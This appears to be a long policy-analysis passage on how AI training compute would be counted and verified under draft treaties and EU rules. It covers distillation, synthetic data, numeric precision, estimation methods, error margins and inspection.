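Distillation lets a small model acquire abilities that took much more compute to develop. Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving the teacher model's training out of the count. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of training its teacher, R1. DeepSeek's breakdown of V3's chip time also does not separately list the time spent generating R1's outputs.

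Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing earlier models can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to about ten times. Besides distillation, they consider two related methods from reinforcement learning:

- In kickstarting, a student learns from a teacher's demonstrations and may go on to surpass it. One experiment matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
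- In reincarnation, a new model reuses what earlier ones learned. Researchers reported savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier model and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

Tenfold is probably too high for language models. Some of the evidence for distillation compares the student model's size with its teacher's. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, Google's BERT, but a smaller student does not necessarily perform as well. In Pistillo and Villalobos's chart of distilled language models, the best students save 60 per cent of the compute at equal performance, a factor of 2.5. They acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure savings. The models are also several years old, and the comparisons do not give the compute used to generate the teachers' outputs.

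A particular concern is that a developer could train a teacher model above a reporting threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model below the threshold. This matters less under a treaty cap, because training the hidden teacher would already be a violation. The harder cases are teachers that existed before the treaty and teachers just under the cap.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. A law could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold about tenfold for models that reuse others. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the first remedy would prohibit any student of the 50 to 100 models that had passed that level by mid-2025. The second would limit students to 10^23 FLOP, but it needs a definition of a student. V3 learned from R1 only in post-training, which took 0.2 per cent of V3's chip time. If that makes V3 a student, a small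 amount of distilled data cuts the whole model's limit tenfold.

### What a recursive count includes

Aguirre's rule in Keep the Future Human closes the distillation loophole by adding all of the teacher model's training compute to the student's total, however little text the teacher supplied. If the teacher took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, the student's total rises by that amount whether it trains on one page of the teacher's text or a trillion tokens, plus the small amount of compute used to generate the text. A popular teacher's training compute could be counted in the totals of thousands of models, and one forgotten document in the training data could put a model over the legal limit.

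This is a practical problem because many web pages now contain machine-written text, usually without a label, and developers collect pages by the billion. Suppose a developer's collection includes text from twelve unrelated models, each trained with 9×10^25 FLOP. Counting the compute used to train those models would add 1.08×10^27 FLOP to the developer's total, exceeding Aguirre's cap of 10^27 before the developer has trained anything. With a cap of 10^24, text from one modern model would be enough to exceed the limit.

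Aguirre wants a conservative count, which includes any computation unless there is clear reason to believe it could not have affected the result. The developer therefore cannot assume that people wrote unlabelled text. Two states could apply this rule in good faith and still disagree about how to treat nearly every web page written since chatbots became common.

A treaty could ignore teachers whose text makes up less than, say, 1 per cent of the training tokens, so that stray web pages would matter less. But checking whether a teacher's share is below 1 per cent takes the same records as checking whether its text was used at all. A small share can also have a large effect, since developers often save their best data for the end of training.

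### How much must a person change?

Aguirre stops tracing where a human has made a "significant change" to the material. This makes sense for a novelist who uses a chatbot's outline, because most of what the final book contains came from the novelist. It also keeps the count from running back through everything that people have read. But Aguirre does not define "significant", and several common kinds of work are hard to classify:

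- An editor corrects the grammar in a machine-written article and checks the facts.
- A teacher reads ten machine-written explanations and publishes the best one unchanged.
- A journalist rewrites a chatbot's summary completely but adds no new information.
- A mathematician changes one sign in a machine-written proof, which makes a wrong proof right.

Measuring the share of words changed would give the wrong answer in the last two cases. The journalist changes every word, but the content still comes from the model, while the mathematician makes the proof worth learning from by changing a single character. In the second case, the teacher selects a text without changing it. Human selection matters elsewhere in Aguirre's rule, which leaves out trial models that people decide to discard. A state could argue that choosing a text is also a human contribution, and another could answer that the rule's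 wording requires a change.

A company could also exploit the cut-off fairly cheaply. Suppose it hires people to spend two minutes revising each of 10 million machine-written documents. That takes about 333,000 hours, or two months for 1,000 workers. At 500 tokens per document, the company ends up with 5 billion tokens, enough for a good deal of fine-tuning. If two minutes of revision counts as significant, none of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total.

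Dalrymple's cut-off date of September 2021 avoids this judgement for older archives, but it leaves developers with the same problem for newer text.

### Are there records?

A developer that runs its own teacher model can work out the compute from the number of tokens the model generates. This is harder when the data comes from someone else. In its 2025 draft, the AI Office acknowledged that a developer may not know how much compute went into a dataset it bought or generated with another company's model. The developer also may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The draft allowed reasonable estimates if the developer documented the method.

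In the earlier example, the buyer may know only that the dataset has 2 trillion tokens and that the teacher has 40 billion parameters. Generation took 1.6×10^23 FLOP if the seller kept all the output and 1.6×10^24 FLOP if the seller kept a tenth, so the buyer can't calculate the total without the rejection rate.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission on the German parliament's lobby register, asked the EU to drop this requirement. It argues that developers rarely train on the whole of a synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the part they use is "technically infeasible". This objection seems too strong for data that a developer makes itself, because the Commission also counts the compute behind the discarded part, so the developer need not separate the two. The objection is more convincing for old datasets that several teams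 have mixed and filtered.

The count is also ambiguous when a developer uses one synthetic dataset to train several models, say five. The Commission's general rule suggests that each model's total includes all the compute used to generate the data, because all of it contributed to each model. A state could instead propose counting a fifth of that compute toward each model. The guidelines do not discuss this.

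According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers in the EU must now state whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and identify those models. An inspector could use this to trace a student model to its teacher models, but Aguirre's total stays unknown if a teacher's developer has never published the teacher's training compute. For closed models, Casper and colleagues suggest estimating training compute from context and the market price of compute.

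### When inference feeds training

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that running a model for longer could undermine limits on training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tests this argument against public data. The post came out of a MIRI fellowship but does not represent MIRI's views.

Ord describes two routes. The simpler one is to let a finished model reason for longer each time it answers. The other is to produce training data. A model reasons at length about hard problems and gives better answers than it could give quickly. The developer then trains a model of similar size to give those answers directly. The new model can reason at length from a higher starting level, and the developer repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. It searched through possible moves to improve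 on its immediate choice, and training taught it to prefer the move the search had found.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by using about 25 times as many tokens at inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). The token counts behind this figure suggest a smaller increase, of about 14 times. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The increase in operations is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use fewer operations per token.

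Reasoning for longer can make up for less training compute only to a point. Scores stop improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at every number of tokens. The benefit of extra tokens also varies by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gained about five times as much from them as the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but the smaller model gained more on another test. This is fairly good evidence that, for a fixed model, training compute still matters even when the model reasons for longer.

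It is much weaker evidence against the loop, because each round trains a new model and may raise the limit. Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence on the loop circumstantial. The cost of running a standard set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, so generating long chains of reasoning is becoming much cheaper. The estimate is very unstable, since a different way of averaging gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 with one outlying group removed. Developers are also training models that are small for their training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. Neither trend shows whether any company is running the loop.

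The 73-fold fall is in the dollar price. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins reduce the price without reducing the number of operations, so the figure is a better guide to how attractive the loop is than to how much compute it takes. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, a common way to produce synthetic data in which a model makes many attempts and the developer keeps the best. The loop could therefore work better than these results suggest.

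Each counting rule would treat the loop differently. Suppose a developer runs five rounds, each using 5×10^23 FLOP to generate private data and 3×10^23 FLOP to train a new student from scratch. MIRI's draft would count five separate runs of 3×10^23 FLOP, all lawful. The Commission's rule would count 8×10^23 FLOP for the last student, leaving out the earlier rounds because they went into training its teachers. Aguirre's rule would count all five rounds, or 4×10^24 FLOP, plus the compute used to train the model that started the loop.

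If the developer instead continues training the same parameters in every round, the Commission's figure rises to at least 4×10^24, and each round exceeds MIRI's lower cap of 10^23 for post-training. Both rules would therefore favour training each student from scratch, even if reusing the old parameters would take less compute.

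## What counts as one operation?

Two states that agree on which computations to count must still agree on what one operation is. A chip can do the same multiplication with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise (4 bits can represent only 16 values), but chips move and multiply them faster. Developers therefore use the shortest numbers that still allow training to work. The drafts differ in how they count these operations.

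### Four definitions

Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Under a literal reading, a model trained entirely in 16-bit arithmetic would have a total of zero. However, chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, so a state could argue that only the additions count. Miotti more likely meant that other operations should be converted to 32-bit equivalents, but the treaty gives no conversion rate.

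Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the total number in the format used, "whichever is higher". Conversion can therefore only raise the count, and only for arithmetic above 16 bits. The draft does not define equivalence. One FP32 operation equals two FP16 operations if equivalence is measured by number of bits, but the ratio could be much larger if it is measured by speed. According to a footnote in Keep the Future Human's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, hardware performance varies about tenfold depending on precision and chip architecture. The footnote uses FP16 as the standard but leaves the conversion factors to be established.

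The European Commission counts every operation equally. The table applies each rule to 10^24 operations. Where a rule requires a conversion factor but gives none, the table uses an assumed weight proportional to the operation's number of bits.

| Rule | FP32 | FP16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, read literally | 10^24 | 0 | 0 |
| Miotti, converted by bits | 10^24 | 5×10^23 | 2.5×10^23 |
| Scher and colleagues | 2×10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
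| Keep the Future Human | 2×10^24 | 10^24 | 5×10^23 |
| European Commission | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

Real runs mix formats, and MIRI's draft does not specify whether "whichever is higher" applies to each operation or to the whole run. Suppose a run performs 8×10^23 operations in FP8 and 1.5×10^23 in FP32. The total is 9.5×10^23, and the FP16 equivalent, scaled by bit width, is 7×10^23. The higher figure for the whole run is therefore 9.5×10^23, which is under the cap. Taking the higher figure for each operation gives 8×10^23 plus 3×10^23, or 1.1×10^24, which is over the cap. Few runs would do this much 32-bit arithmetic, since matrix multiplications dominate training and developers do most of them at lower precision.

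### How far low precision has spread

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, projected in *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) that the FP8 format could be the standard for training by around 2028. It could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and could not do so for many recent high-profile ones.

FP8 seems to have spread faster than that. The March 2026 version of NVIDIA's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) calls FP8 training "now widely adopted". *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 70 days of pretraining on 512 chips in MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor. The open training code in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also supports MXFP8. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips handle MXFP8 directly,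 while its older Hopper chips, such as the H100, handle only ordinary FP8.

Training in 4 bits is newer, but it is no longer limited to small experiments. NVIDIA pretrained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, and knew of no larger successful run of this kind. The model has 55 billion active parameters, so its training compute by the usual formula is about 6.6×10^24 FLOP, well above MIRI's cap.

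Training in 4-bit arithmetic can still be unstable. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes and found no definitive solution. A model with 8 billion parameters became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4-bit arithmetic. Keeping the last 15 per cent of the network in BF16, a 16-bit format, allowed training to continue to a trillion tokens.

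### Is a 4-bit operation worth less?

A rule that weights operations by bits would count a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If the cap is a proxy for capability, that discount is far too large. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares a 4-bit training run with copies of the model that branched off at three points and continued in BF16, a 16-bit format, for 74 billion tokens each. The 4-bit run's error was less than 0.4 per cent higher on average.

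Pistillo and Villalobos's scaling law, with its exponent of 0.15, turns this gap into compute:

1.004^(−1/0.15) ≈ 0.97

The 4-bit run did about as well as a 16-bit run with 3 per cent less compute. With the best recipe that Agrusa and colleagues tested, the gap for the 8-billion-parameter model at the end of training was just under 1.2 per cent, equivalent to about 8 per cent less compute. Some layers stayed in higher precision in both comparisons, so the results do not isolate the value of a purely 4-bit operation, but they suggest a discount of a few per cent, far below 75 per cent.

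Weighting by bits would also require a record of which format each operation used. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the final 16 layers, the attention projections and several other parts stayed in higher precision. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a run that used NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then BF16 up to 6 trillion. If every operation in the first stage had used 4 bits, the weighted total would be 43 per cent of the operations performed. The true figure is higher because only some of that stage's matrix multiplications used 4-bit numbers.

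Weighted units are useful for comparing how much computing models need, which is why *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses "equivalent FP8 FLOPs". But the weights are hard to fix in a treaty. The DeepSeek-V4 model multiplies 4-bit parameters by 8-bit numbers, which current chips do no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. According to DeepSeek, future hardware could make this a third more efficient. A conversion rate based on speed would then change with the hardware, and one based on bits would need to specify which of the two numbers sets the rate.

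### Multiply-adds, zeros and whole numbers

Matrix multiplication repeats two steps: multiply two numbers, then add the product to a running sum. Chips usually do both in a single instruction, called a multiply-accumulate. The formula 6PD counts this as two operations, and so does Keep the Future Human, which defines a FLOP as one addition or multiplication. MIRI's draft refers only to "mathematical operations done". A state could count each multiply-accumulate as one operation and halve its total, which would bring a run of 1.8×10^24 FLOP within the limit, at 9×10^23. The case for counting this way is weak, because the draft's own formula for chip speed counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Adding a sentence to the definition of FLOP would rule it out.

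A chip's advertised speed can overstate its training speed by the same factor. Some chips skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and manufacturers quote a "sparse" peak speed that assumes half the numbers are zero. Ordinary training doesn't benefit from this. Scher and colleagues specify non-sparse speed.

The European Commission's hardware formula multiplies the number of chips, the time, the peak speed and the utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved), but does not specify which peak speed to use. Its worked example uses the H100's non-sparse FP16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second. With 370,000 chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation, that gives 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The sparse peak would give 1.3×10^24 FLOP at the same utilisation.

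The peak also depends on precision. When Epoch AI converts between training compute and cost, it assumes 16-bit speed unless the developer has said it used FP8. If a developer used FP8 without disclosing it, an estimate from chip-hours could be as low as half the true figure.

A treaty would also have to specify whether whole-number (integer) operations count. Agrusa and colleagues cite two methods for training with 8-bit integers, SwitchBack and JetFire, and earlier work with 4-bit integers. California's SB 53 explicitly counts integer operations. MIRI's "total operations (in the format used)" could include them, but the phrase is part of a definition of floating-point operations. The Commission counts operations equally whatever their "floating-point precision", which also leaves it unclear whether integer operations count. At 4 bits, the choice between integers and floating-point numbers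 hardly matters to a developer, since each can take only 16 values, but it could decide whether a treaty covers the training run.

### Where the formula and the chip disagree

The formula 6PD assumes that every token uses every parameter exactly once. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 3.2×10^26 FLOP, which overstates the compute, while counting only the active ones gives 9.7×10^24. A looped model passes each token through some of the same layers several times, so 6PD understates its compute unless P counts each reuse.

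V4-Pro's count of 9.7×10^24 operations is 3 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and it leaves out post-training and the part of attention that involves no parameters. Including either could put the model over the threshold. The usual attention formula, 6 · S · d · L, would not correct the count properly, because it assumes that each token draws on all the text before it. V4-Pro compresses earlier text and, in some layers, reads only selected parts. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27 per cent as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, measured in FP8 equivalents, although it has more active parameters. Two states could reach different totals by applying a standard formula to a design it does not fit. A rule could avoid this by requiring a count of the operations the model actually performs.

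Chips may also do the same arithmetic twice, when a developer recomputes intermediate results to save memory. The European Commission excludes the repeated arithmetic from its count. MIRI's draft appears to include it, which could raise the count for a training run from 9×10^23 to 1.2×10^24 FLOP and put the run over the limit, although the finished model would be the same.

Counting recomputation penalises a state whose chips have less memory, since its developers have to recompute more. It also makes the total depend on a software setting. DeepSeek's training software lets developers choose which blocks of numbers to recompute, so recomputation can add anywhere from nothing to a third to the total. Excluding it gives a better proxy for capability. The practical case for including it is that an inspector who measures a chip's activity sees all the operations and cannot easily tell which ones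 are repeats.

### Two units in one draft

MIRI's draft limits unmonitored clusters as well as training runs, and it measures the two differently. The unit for clusters is the H100-equivalent, which is 990 trillion FP16 operations per second or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840. TPP, a measure that US export controls also use, multiplies speed by bit length:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits per number)

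An H100's TPP in FP16 is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Its TPP is the same in FP8, because the chip performs about twice as many operations per second, each with half as many bits. But each FP8 operation counts in full towards the training cap, so a cluster at the limit of 16 H100-equivalents can add to a run's total about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16.

This explains the draft's estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 at 50 per cent utilisation:

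10^24 / (16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3×10^7 seconds, or 2 years

The same chips would need four years in FP16, the unit that defines the cluster limit. The two-year estimate is correct under the draft's counting rule, but mixing units could lead to a dispute. An inspector who multiplied the cluster's FP16 rating by two years and 50 per cent utilisation would get 5×10^23 FLOP for a run that had reached the cap. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* has the same definitions and therefore the same mismatch.

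With 4-bit chips, the gap could double again. If speed doubled each time the number of bits halved, a cluster with the same TPP could reach 10^24 FLOP in one year. Real gains vary widely. Training *Dory1.0-4B*, a small model, was only about 20 per cent faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. NVIDIA reports that one of its benchmark runs in NVFP4 was 1.9 times as fast as its earlier FP8 entry, though other improvements may have contributed.

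It is also unclear how to rate a chip with several peak speeds. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip at 35×10^15 operations per second for 4-bit training and 50×10^15 for 4-bit inference. Under the TPP formula, the chip counts as 8.8 H100s using the training figure and 12.6 using the inference figure.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes stricter verification for clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s but does not specify the numerical precision of those operations. A cluster would reach that threshold with about 1,000 H100s in FP16, 500 H100s in FP8, or 29 Rubin chips at their 4-bit training speed.

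### Chips with different designs

Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, argue that a FLOP is becoming a poor unit for comparing chips. Their main example is a chip from FuriosaAI built around tensor contractions, a more general form of matrix multiplication. They say one of its FLOPs does more computation per unit of data than a FLOP on an ordinary AI chip. Other designs keep memory on the chip or build a particular model into the circuits. Shafiq and Biewer want analysts to track each type of chip separately.

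Their argument is stronger against limits on clusters than against a cap on training. Two chips with the same rated speed may do very different amounts of useful work, so measuring a cluster in H100-equivalents could understate what a new chip design can do. But a tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, and someone who knows the model's design can count them without knowing which chip performed them.

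That method works less well if a chip replaces general multiplication with circuits specific to one model. The parameters in such a chip are fixed, so it could not train the model built into it, but it could generate synthetic data for training another. In a footnote to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre mentions a more fundamental unit, the operations of individual logic gates, the switches that all digital arithmetic is built from. He does not adopt it because such counts are not commonly available.

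## How accurately could the count be made and checked?

A developer works out the total from quantities it already records, such as chip-hours and training tokens, because it cannot tally 10^24 operations one by one. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to do this, one starting from the chips and the other from the model's design. Developers may also choose another method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent and write down their assumptions.

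### One run, two methods

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. The architecture-based method multiplies the operations in one full pass, forward and backward, by the number of passes. For ordinary pretraining this comes to about 6PD, where P includes only the active parameters.

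DeepSeek published enough about V3 to try both methods on its pretraining. The architecture-based total is 3.3×10^24 FLOP. For the hardware-based total, DeepSeek reports 2,664,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100: 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running flat out, they would have performed

2.664×10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89×10^14 ≈ 9.5×10^24 FLOP

No training run gets near its chips' full speed, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples.

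| Method | Assumption | V3's pretraining (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3×10^24 |
| Hardware | 16-bit peak speed, 20% utilisation | 1.9×10^24 |
| Hardware | 16-bit peak speed, 35% utilisation | 3.3×10^24 |
| Hardware | 16-bit peak speed, 50% utilisation | 4.7×10^24 |
| Hardware | 8-bit peak speed, 50% utilisation | 9.5×10^24 |

The number of chips and their running time are easy to establish, since someone pays for them by the hour. Nearly all the spread in the table comes from utilisation and the choice of peak speed, which depends on numerical precision.

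DeepSeek could measure its utilisation rather than guess it, but the result would depend on which measure it used. The usual one, model FLOP utilisation, compares the tokens the chips processed per second with the most they could have processed. Calculating it requires the number of operations per token, which comes from the model's design. Multiplying by this U therefore gives the architecture-based total again, and agreement between the two methods would prove nothing. Many monitoring tools use "utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip was doing any work, which can be close to 100 per cent while the chip achieves a third of its peak speed. The guidelines call for "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure. Entering 95 per cent for V3 would nearly triple the total, to 9×10^24.

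An independent figure would have to come from counters in the chips that record how much arithmetic the chips perform. Those counters would include recomputation, which some rules exclude.

Model H, the Commission's H100 example, shows how much the two methods' results can differ. Its hardware-based total is 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The model has 1 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens for the formula 6PD to give the same total. No other language model in the annex used more than 36 trillion tokens, and at that number the formula would give 2.2×10^23 FLOP for Model H. The annex does not give Model H's token count, so a reader cannot tell which figure is closer to the compute actually used. The real utilisation may have been much lower than 50 per cent, or the chips may also have done other work, such as running a teacher model.

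In the architecture-based method, D has to include every repetition of the data. The annex's Model G used a dataset of only 61 billion tokens but went through it 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. Using the dataset's size as D would give a total 164 times too low.

Long texts cause a smaller error. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation. About 5 per cent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and the formula leaves out the extra attention computation they require. A gap of 6 or 7 per cent hardly matters for most purposes. But if the formula gives 9.5×10^23 for a run, the same gap would bring the detailed total to about 1.015×10^24, just over MIRI's cap.

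The formula also fails when most of the computation happens outside the training passes. The Go program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4×10^13 operations to search for each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to train on that move. Applying the formula only to the training passes would count less than 0.2 per cent of the total. The hardware-based method would include the search automatically, as long as it ran on the developer's own chips.

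This is one reason Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method to regulators. It works for any training technique, and it reveals less about the model's design and data, which companies guard closely. Its drawback is that it cannot separate activities that share a chip, because the utilisation figure covers them all. A rule with many exclusions, like the one in the Commission's guidelines, therefore needs either the architecture-based method or separate chips for the excluded work. Erben and colleagues advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques at all.

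### How good could a developer's own figure be?

The count could be very accurate for a plain pretraining run. Every step repeats the same calculation on the same number of tokens, so a developer can count the operations in one step with software called a FLOP profiler and multiply by the number of steps. Erben and colleagues warn that the result is still approximate, because drivers and compilers change exactly which operations a chip performs. They do not quantify the effect, but an error of a few per cent seems plausible for a conventional model, far below the EU's 30 per cent margin.

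Treaty drafts that require advance approval depend on an estimate made before training starts. Erben and colleagues describe how this estimate improves as training approaches. Three to twelve months before, a developer may have an approximate number of parameters, and the estimate is very uncertain. Two to six weeks before, the developer can base it on measurements from small-scale trials. By the time the developer commits its chips, between two weeks and a few days before the start, it has a final configuration and can estimate the total with high confidence. Erben and colleagues recommend that EU developers notify the Commission at that point. That would be rather late for a treaty, because inspectors would have at most two weeks to examine the plan, with thousands of expensive chips already committed.

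Equipment failures mostly delay a training run, and apart from the repeated steps they add little to the number of operations. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something breaks about every half hour. During Llama 3's training, failures came about every three hours and lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is much harder to estimate in advance than the compute used for pretraining, but a developer that has logged every generated token can calculate it afterwards almost as accurately.

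### A 30 per cent margin at a hard limit

The Commission's margin is 30 per cent "of the reported estimate". A developer that declares 9×10^23 FLOP could therefore have used from 6.3×10^23 to 1.17×10^24. Under a cap of 10^24, a developer could honestly declare a figure below the limit for a run that exceeded it by 17 per cent.

The EU can live with this. A developer near 10^25 FLOP either notifies the Commission or does not, and the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class on other grounds if the estimate was too low. None of the draft treaties explains what a margin of error would mean for a prohibition. There are at least three possibilities, and they produce quite different limits:

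| What has to stay below 10^24 FLOP | Highest lawful declaration | Highest true total within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| The declared figure | 10^24 | 1.3×10^24 |
| The top of the margin | 7.7×10^23 | 10^24 |
| The bottom of the margin | 1.43×10^24 | 1.86×10^24 |

Two states could easily assume different rows. The state doing the training would want the bottom of the margin to count, because no state should be held in breach until the evidence shows it, while its rival would want the top. Only the second row keeps the true total under the cap, but under it a careful developer loses almost a quarter of its allowance. It also gives developers a reason to measure more accurately. If the treaty let a state claim a smaller margin when its records supported one, a developer accurate to 5 per cent could declare up to 9.5×10^23.

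Margins get more complicated when a total combines figures from several developers. Suppose one declares 6×10^23 FLOP for a base model and another adds 3×10^23, each accurate to 30 per cent. If both have erred in the same direction, the combined error is up to 2.7×10^23. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical combined error would be

√(1.8² + 0.9²) × 10^23 ≈ 2.0×10^23

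Developers who assume the same wrong utilisation will err in the same direction, so the larger figure is the safer one to plan for.

A wide margin also makes some disputes about definitions pointless. If nobody can measure a run to within 3 per cent, it does not matter whether the count includes the 3 per cent that a developer repeated after a fault. In an extreme case given by Erben and colleagues, the Allen Institute for AI used about 5×10^20 FLOP to train its Tülu 405B model on preferred and rejected answers, while training the underlying model took about 4×10^25. They suggest exempting such small items from detailed tracking. Disputes over rollouts, synthetic data and teacher models still matter, because those items can multiply a total several times over.

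### What outsiders can tell

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most figures in public debate are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the organisation's method, notes that papers often do not report compute in a straightforward way. According to its *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI uses a developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise it calculates compute from the model's design and training data, or from the chips used and the training time, much as a developer would under the EU's rules. It labels a record "Confident" if it is accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30.

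Even the best of these labels, "Confident", allows a wide range of true values. A training run with a "Confident" estimate of 9×10^23 FLOP could have used anywhere from 3×10^23 to 2.7×10^24 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a rival state could be reasonably sure of a breach only if the estimate exceeded 3×10^24.

Outsiders rarely get to compare their estimates with a company's own figures, but they could when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed this in a post, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate what Anthropic needs to train Claude, and that some of the models used clearly less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish accepted that publishing the information had a competitive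 downside.

The disclosure gives a ceiling for most of the year's models without naming them, so nobody can calculate the error in a particular estimate. But one outsider's revision shows how such errors arise. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that the Opus 4 models had initially taken 3×10^26 FLOP. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, the usual formula becomes

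C = 6 · P · (r · P) = 6rP²

which gives 3.0×10^26. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7.3×10^25, about a quarter as much. The number of parameters enters as a square, so overestimating it by 44 per cent is enough to double the total. The new figures are guesses too, chosen to fit what Anthropic had said.

Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic had not specified what kind of FLOP it meant. The old guess assumed 8-bit training on about 50,000 H100s, and the new one assumed 16-bit training on about 25,000. Half as many chips at half the speed also gives a quarter of the compute. The two methods would have agreed on the old guess and would now agree on the new one, because the same person chose the assumptions for both. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two methods differed by no more than a factor of 2, even when researchers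 had to guess some inputs. That is stronger evidence that the arithmetic is reliable than that the guesses are.

Errors of this kind also affect forecasts. Epoch AI counted xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolated the trend to project about 30 such models by the start of 2027. One company's statement suggests that a count based on public estimates could be too high, particularly if forecasters assume that every leading developer will keep increasing its training compute. That statement alone can't refute the projection.

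Erben and colleagues mention that a declared figure could also be checked from outside by testing the model and inferring its training compute from its performance. The Radar Digital report contains good evidence against relying on this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The comparison is rough because the evaluation settings varied. Still, if later training can raise a score this much, and better algorithms raise it further each year, a test result is weak evidence of whether a model took 8×10^23 or 1.2×10^24 operations to train.

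The simplest remedy is for companies to publish the number. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know it and could release it right away. States preparing for a treaty would learn more if companies also disclosed what they had counted.

### How an inspector could check a declared figure

An inspector has to establish both that the declared training happened as described and that the same chips did not do further training that belongs in the total.

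**Chip inventories** set an upper limit on how much computation a site could have done. At its full 8-bit speed, an H100 would need about 140,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, so 195 of them would need 30 days. If a site has had fewer chip-hours than this since the treaty took effect, no run there can have reached the cap, and the inspector does not need to look at any code. This check takes little work and is hard to dispute, but it clears only small sites. A large data centre could perform 10^24 operations many times over in a month, and an inspector cannot tell from an inventory what its chips were doing.

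Cloud companies already log how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they bill for it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check a developer's declaration against these logs and the site's electricity use. On their own, such records give only an upper bound on the size of a run. Erben and colleagues also suggest treating a more than tenfold discrepancy between a developer's two estimates as evidence of a violation. That threshold would be far too loose for a treaty cap, because the two methods normally agree within a factor of 2.

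With the **code and data**, which MIRI's draft gives them, inspectors could do the architecture-based calculation themselves. They would count the operations in one training step and multiply by the number of steps in the log.

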